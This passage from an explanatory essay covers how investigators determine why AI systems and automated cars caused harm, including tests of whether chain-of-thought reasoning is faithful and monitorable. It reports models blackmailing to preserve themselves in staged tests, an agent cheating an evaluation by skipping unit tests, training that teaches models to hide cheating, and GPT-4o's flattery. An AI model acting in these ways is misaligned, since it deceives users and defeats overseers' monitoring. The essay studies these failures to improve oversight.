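| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.80 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 | 0.88 |
| All four | 0.90 |

*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the importance of the reasoning from step i onwards:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here a is the action, q is the input and r is the full reasoning. The score is ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2, from the second sentence onwards, but only ln(0.90 / 0.80), or about 0.12, from the third. By the time it wrote that nobody had opened the folder, the agent was already very likely to delete it.

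So that sentence may be a justification the agent added after deciding. But *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which used this test on Claude models, warns that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it was written before or after the conclusion. The agent may have taken into account that the folder was no longer used without needing to write it down.

Investigators can test whether a reasoning step affected an agent's action by editing the step and rerunning the agent. Suppose an agent deleted a folder after writing that nobody used it. If the step is changed to say that somebody opened the folder that morning, and the agent then keeps the folder, its disuse probably did matter. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applies the same logic to corrupted reasoning, where a changed answer indicates that the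 model was not ignoring the text. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, since the model may have ignored the step or noticed the error and corrected it.

In a third test, investigators paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the action becomes much rarer, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader can't see. Researchers have shown that models can encode reasoning this way. As in other counterfactual tests, investigators should compare how often the action occurs over many runs.

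Investigators can also let the model continue many times from the point where its reasoning was cut, instead of forcing an immediate action. *Thought Branches* (2025) used this method on staged scenarios in which models appeared to blackmail people to preserve themselves. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether the models chose blackmail, although someone reading a single chain of thought would naturally have taken those sentences for the motive. A model may write a deleted sentence again later, so investigators have to check for this.

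All these tests require access to the original model and a way to insert text into its reasoning.

### When written steps are necessary

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it has to write down intermediate results when a task needs a longer sequence of steps. A person may be able to read these results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore treats readable reasoning as a condition for monitoring, meaning that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part has to appear in the text.

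A model's written reasoning is often evidence of why it acted. If an agent writes a specific plan and then carries it out, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping unit tests. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when a task required written reasoning, a monitor could detect nearly everything it was meant to detect.

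But a model may need written reasoning to complete a task without needing it to take account of the factor investigators care about. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 patient attributes. They selected cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one attribute, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results over at least 1,000 runs.

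Suppose a model is right in 50 per cent of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40 per cent when it doesn't. Then at least (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 20 per cent, of its correct answers with the full prompt depended on that information. For the model Qwen3-8B, this minimum averaged 19 per cent for sex and 24 per cent for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never presented either as a reason.

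The researchers also kept the earlier reasoning fixed and added the missing attribute at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for thyroxine. The attributes therefore affected the answer mostly through the written reasoning, even though it contained no mention of their influence.

Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to appear in a model's written reasoning if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. If they are right, an agent's reasoning will probably show a plan to break into a server but may not show a slight preference for one supplier. They have not tested this prediction, and they studied only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

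### Training and summaries

Training can change how much a chain of thought reveals. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating instead. Even when training rewarded only results, as in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models that learned to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time, according to Young.

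Anthropic (2025) says in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it does not train on the chain of thought. Investigators should ask the developer of any model involved in an incident whether it does the same. If training has penalised the kind of statement they are looking for, its absence from the model's written reasoning is weaker evidence.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Several safety experts also fear that newer model designs will eventually make reasoning completely opaque to people, according to Fortune (2026).

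Investigators may also receive a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text, because several leading developers now show users only a summary. A summary can omit the sentence that reveals a motive, so finding no motive in it is weaker evidence that there was none than finding no motive in the full text. Investigators should ask the developer for the unedited chain of thought and record a hash of it.

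### What investigators can infer

If a model states a motive before acting, investigators can conclude that the idea was in the text it used to choose the action, but not yet that the idea caused the action. The evidence for causation becomes much stronger if removing the statement makes the action less frequent, or if the model's other behaviour fits the motive. Investigators can trust a stated plan more readily than a stated motive because they can check each step of the plan against the log.

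If the model doesn't mention a factor, investigators can't conclude that it had no influence. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden instruction influenced an agent, and that the agent would never report an influence that wasn't there. How much its silence should change their estimate depends on how often it mentions real influences:

| Real influences that the agent mentions | Chance of influence, given silence |
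|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 5% | 49% |

Reruns can provide the missing evidence. In the salary-file example, the file leaked in 31 of 50 runs with the hidden text and in none of 50 without it, though the true rate without the text could still be about 6 per cent. By Bürger and colleagues' formula, at least (0.62 − 0.06) / 0.62, or roughly 90 per cent, of the leaks in runs with the text depended on it. If the reruns match the conditions of that morning, the hidden text very probably caused the real leak, even if the assistant never mentioned it in its reasoning.

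## Why do some investigations end without an answer?

Investigators can determine the probable cause of an accident without finding out what the AI system did. In the San Antonio BlueCruise crash, they established that the driver had failed to respond, but not whether the car had ever detected the Honda in front of it. An inquiry can get stuck like this for several reasons, which need different remedies:

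| Reason | Could money remove it? | Could law? | Could design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the information | Only if a later test can fill the gap | Yes, by requiring a record | Yes, by adding a recorder |
| The record no longer exists | Sometimes, by paying for data recovery | Yes, by requiring companies to keep it | Yes, by storing a second copy elsewhere |
| Somebody refuses access | Rarely | Mostly | Partly, if outsiders can read the data without the company |
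| Nobody can reproduce the behaviour | Sometimes, by paying for more runs | Partly, by requiring companies to keep old versions | Mostly, by saving inputs, settings and random seeds |
| Nobody can interpret the internals | Partly, by paying for experiments | No | Partly, by logging intermediate results |
| Several causes fit the evidence equally well | Only if a test can distinguish them | Only by requiring the right record | Yes, by recording the step where the causes differ |
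| Many choices caused the harm together | Partly, by paying to retrain the system | No | Partly, by introducing changes one at a time |

Most of these remedies work only if they are in place before the accident. Afterwards, a court can order a company to open its files and investigators can pay for tests, but they can't recover a sensor reading that nobody saved.

### The gaps in the San Antonio investigation

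The San Antonio inquiry ran into several of these obstacles. The BlueCruise module, which should have stored what the car detected, had saved nothing about the crash. According to the NTSB, the 1999 Honda was too old for investigators to download its airbag data. They couldn't retrieve its past fault codes either, because the transmission had jammed in drive. The Ford's driver had a second phone with an internet calling number. Google, which owns the number, had supplied no records by the time the report came out, despite several emails and subpoenas. The driver declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed.

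Some of the unanswered questions had nothing to do with AI. Investigators never found out why the Honda had stopped in the middle lane, though its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. A stretched filament in a rear bulb showed that a light was on at impact, but investigators could not tell whether it was the brake light or the parking light.

The car's behaviour remains unexplained mainly because the BlueCruise data is missing. The NTSB had already listed the need for recording requirements for driving automation in its 2020 report on the Mountain View crash. But such a requirement might not have been enough in San Antonio, because Ford had designed the module to store this data and it still failed to do so. If Ford is right that the module lost power, a small backup power supply might have saved the data.

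Paying for more tests could also have reduced the uncertainty. The NTSB did not examine whether this type of camera and radar system can recognise a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed, because the cars did not have to meet any performance requirement. In the established test programmes of the time, cars approached a stopped car at no more than about 50 mph, but the Ford was travelling at 75 mph. Investigators could have driven the same model towards a soft dummy car at that speed in the dark. The results would have shown how often the sensors miss such a vehicle and how often the software discards a detection, though they would not have proved what happened in San Antonio.

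### When the evidence fits two causes equally well

Evidence underdetermines the cause of an accident when two or more explanations account for it equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why such evidence doesn't help. For two possible causes A and B and a piece of evidence E, it is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

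The odds of A against B after the investigator sees the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if A was the cause, divided by its probability if B was. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a self-driving car with separate perception and planning modules hits a cyclist. Either the perception module failed to detect the cyclist or the planner wrongly treated the path as clear. Of 100 earlier failures in this car model, 60 were perception faults and 40 were planning faults, so the odds of a perception fault start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The event data recorder shows that the car did not brake, but the investigator would expect that with either fault, so the odds stay at 1.5.

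The list of objects that perception passed to the planner would distinguish a perception fault from a planning fault. We assume that a perception fault leaves the cyclist off the list in 95 per cent of cases and puts him in the wrong place in the rest. We also assume that with a planning fault he is missing in only 2 per cent of cases, because the recorder lost an entry.

| Evidence | Probability if perception failed | Probability if planning failed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a perception fault afterwards |
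|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car did not brake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| The list also omits the cyclist | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 99% |
| The list also includes the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 7% |

More evidence would not help if it were equally likely under both explanations. Tyre marks, airbag data and a witness's video might all confirm that the car didn't brake, but each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 however much of this evidence the investigator collects.

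Experts can also reach opposite conclusions from the same record without either making an error. The manufacturer's expert might start with odds of 1 to 9 for a perception fault, because the company's own tests revealed few of them. On the braking record alone, he would put the chance of such a fault at 10 per cent and the investigator would put it at 60. If the list turned out to omit the cyclist, their estimates would rise to 84 and 99 per cent. When the evidence is weak, a report should therefore state what its author assumed at the start.

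### What the record could and could not distinguish

The San Antonio car's event data recorder showed that automatic braking was switched on but that the car had not requested braking. In a footnote, the NTSB takes this to mean that the system "did not detect a forward hazard". But the Philadelphia car's recorder showed the same thing, and data from that car's BlueCruise module showed that the system had reported a stationary vehicle just before impact, with too little confidence to brake. The recorder entry alone therefore does not show whether the sensors missed a vehicle or the software discarded it.

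The footnote may mean only that the system didn't recognise anything as a hazard. Readers could still take it as a finding that the sensors missed the Honda, although the report says elsewhere that this information was not available.

Investigators used a simple test to get a much clearer answer about another Texas crash. In April 2021, a Tesla crashed in Spring, a suburb of Houston, killing two men. Nobody was behind the wheel when help arrived, so people asked whether Autopilot had been driving. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the NTSB found that Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines, and that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact.

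Cruise control might still have been on, so investigators tested how fast the car accelerated with it. InsideEVs quotes their finding that the car accelerated more slowly in the test than the event data recorder showed. The recorded acceleration would have been nearly impossible if cruise control had been controlling the speed, so the likelihood ratio was very far from 1. A driver can also press the accelerator while cruise control is on, but the driver is then responsible for the extra speed. Investigators didn't need perception data because they were asking only whether the driver or cruise control had made the car accelerate.

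The 2026 crash in Katy shows the limits of the same kind of record. Engadget reports that the driver said he had switched on Full Self-Driving while changing the music and then "passed out". According to a Tesla vice-president, the driver was still pressing the accelerator after the crash. The pedal data is strong evidence that he, not the software, made the car speed up, but he could have either lost consciousness or mistaken the accelerator for the brake. More data about the car would probably not distinguish these explanations, but a medical examination or video of the driver might.

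### A drone that hits a child

Investigators may not find an answer even when they have all the data. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examine how an injured person could prove a claim in three invented accidents. They assume that the manufacturer cooperates and supplies its documents, training data and logs.

In one of these cases, a delivery drone is landing in a suburban garden on a windy, cloudy day. A child from next door hears it and runs towards it. The drone does not abort the landing properly, seriously injures the child and then crashes into a parked car. There are several possible causes:

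- The perception software missed the child, perhaps because of mislabelled examples of small objects in its training data.
- The software that plans and controls the flight reacted too late or could not cope with the wind.
- The weather got worse during the flight, and neither the drone nor its operator called off the delivery.
- Somebody jammed the sensors or hacked the drone.

The claimant's expert has the perception system's inputs, outputs and internal states for the last few minutes before the impact. If the system kept a list of moving obstacles, she can check whether the child is on it. His absence would be evidence of a defect, and might be enough for a court to presume that the defect caused the injury. If he is on the list, she can compare the planned path, the wind and the rotor commands to find out why the drone kept descending.

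But the drone may use a single network that turns sensor data directly into rotor commands, so there is no list to check. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the expert might find a correlation between a suspected cause and the accident but be unable to prove causation. The manufacturer might also show that the same drone would have aborted the landing in slightly different weather.

Even a list of the objects a robot detected may not be enough to explain an accident. In another of their examples, a street-cleaning robot collides with a pushchair parked in front of a banner with similar colours. The list doesn't include the pushchair, so the robot evidently failed to detect it. But the pushchair's brake may have been off, and it might have rolled into the robot too suddenly for the robot to stop even if it had detected the pushchair. The expert has proved a fault in perception,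 but not that the fault caused the collision.

The study is right that an expert can't simply read the cause from a network's internal states, but she could learn more from experiments than it suggests. With the network and the recorded inputs, she could replay the landing and change the light, the wind readings or the child's position. The manufacturer's evidence about the weather might even help her. If the drone aborted 190 of 200 simulated landings in slightly calmer air but only 60 of 200 in the recorded wind, the wind clearly made a difference. If that wind was within the limits the manufacturer had set for the operator, the result would be good evidence of a defect.

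Such experiments would still not identify which training examples or design choices made the network fail in wind. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that the law should ease the burden of proof in these cases, as the presumptions in the EU's new product liability rules do.

### OpenAI and the flattering model

Developers can also fail to explain their own systems. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI had the weights, the training data, the test results and the earlier version, which is as much access as any outside investigator could hope for.

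OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer and more tentative account. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first explanation as thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

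According to the second account, OpenAI trains the model by having it write answers and scoring them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they may have made the model more prone to flattery. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

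If several changes interact, asking which one caused the flattery may not have a single answer. Suppose an update includes changes A and B, and testers count the flattering answers from four versions of the model:

| Changes included | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A only | 6% |
| B only | 7% |
| Both | 30% |

The whole update increased flattery by 25 percentage points. Removing A from the finished update would cut flattery by 23 points, and removing B would cut it by 24. These reductions add up to 47 points, more than the total increase, because most of the harm required both changes. There is therefore no uniquely correct way to divide the blame between them.

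A developer can measure such interactions by retraining the model with different combinations of changes. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, which might be affordable. OpenAI says its updates often combine many small adjustments, and ten of them would need 1,024 versions. Removing one change at a time would need only ten more versions, but it would miss the cause if either of two changes was enough to produce the flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any experiments of this kind. Ezell and colleagues call the scientific understanding of how training choices lead to bad behaviour preliminary, and suggest that a proper analysis of this incident would improve it.

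OpenAI could explain much more clearly why it had released the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The company went with the test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

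This is OpenAI's own account, but the company admits a mistake in it and has records of its decisions. The explanation also led OpenAI to say it would test for flattery before future releases, a remedy that didn't depend on knowing which reward signal was responsible.

### Are some decisions beyond explanation?

People disagree about whether failures like these are inevitable. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider opacity an intrinsic feature of certain AI systems, even for the people who built them, and expect it to last because they think more accurate models tend to be harder to interpret. (Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models, disputes this trade-off.)

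Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that software is never fundamentally mysterious. People build or operate a system for a purpose and make choices and assumptions along the way, so others can always understand it at a higher level through its design and goals. Kroll blames existing power structures when a system becomes a black box. On this view, investigators can examine how a company designed, tested and supervised its system without explaining every output.

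Walmsley observes in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that people often neither want nor need a complete understanding of the technology they use. They rely on what it is designed to do, as most people do with a lift. But he adds that this applies only if the system functions correctly, which is in doubt after an accident.

In the San Antonio crash, the missing record stopped the investigators before they needed an explanation of a network's internals, so the case doesn't support the argument from complexity. Investigators should check whether someone failed to save the data or refused to hand it over before they accept that a decision can't be explained.

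In the Philadelphia crash, a camera image from one second before impact shows the stopped Hyundai about 100 feet (30 metres) ahead, with what looks like a person beside it. But the car's record shows that the camera system detected no threat, and the NTSB does not explain why. The agency was still able to examine the design, including Ford's requirement for high confidence before emergency braking, and conclude that the crash was probably beyond what the system could handle.

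Regulators can also set a standard that doesn't depend on explaining the network. From September 2029, most new cars in the United States must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least brake for one at up to about 90 mph, including at night. A car model that can't do this in tests under the specified conditions fails the standard, whatever the reason. This approach is close to what Kroll recommends, and it's probably a better way to prevent crashes than trying to explain each one. But a single crash on the road wouldn't prove a breach, because the conditions might differ from those in the tests.

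The GPT-4o case gives each side some support. OpenAI had full access and still could not say with confidence what had caused the flattery, but examining its testing and its decision to release the update was enough to identify a useful remedy. The uncertainty may also have come as much from the cost of retraining as from any limit on what people can understand.

Kroll's approach is weakest at proving what caused a particular injury. If the drone's manufacturer never tested landings in wind, it was careless, but testing might not have prevented the child's injury. Statistics can sometimes help. Suppose the drone's software fails to abort 60 of 2,000 simulated landings in which a child runs towards the drone, and the previous version failed to abort only 10. Then at least (0.030 − 0.005) / 0.030, or 83 per cent, of the new version's failures would not have happened with the old one.

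If the simulations closely resemble the accident, the expert can conclude, without interpreting the network, that the update was more likely than not to blame. She can't reach a conclusion this way if there is no earlier version or other reasonable design to compare the network with, or if the accident was too unusual to simulate well.

None of the real investigations described here clearly failed because a network was impossible to interpret. In Tempe, for example, the NTSB concluded that the software failed to classify Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. That explanation is incomplete. Rerunning the software with altered sensor data might have helped complete it, but neither of the NTSB's reports describes such a test. The argument that networks are too complex to interpret may become stronger as end-to-end networks replace modular software, because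 investigators will have fewer intermediate results to check. Even then, they could not establish that a network is impossible to interpret without experimenting on the exact version that was running, with the inputs it received.
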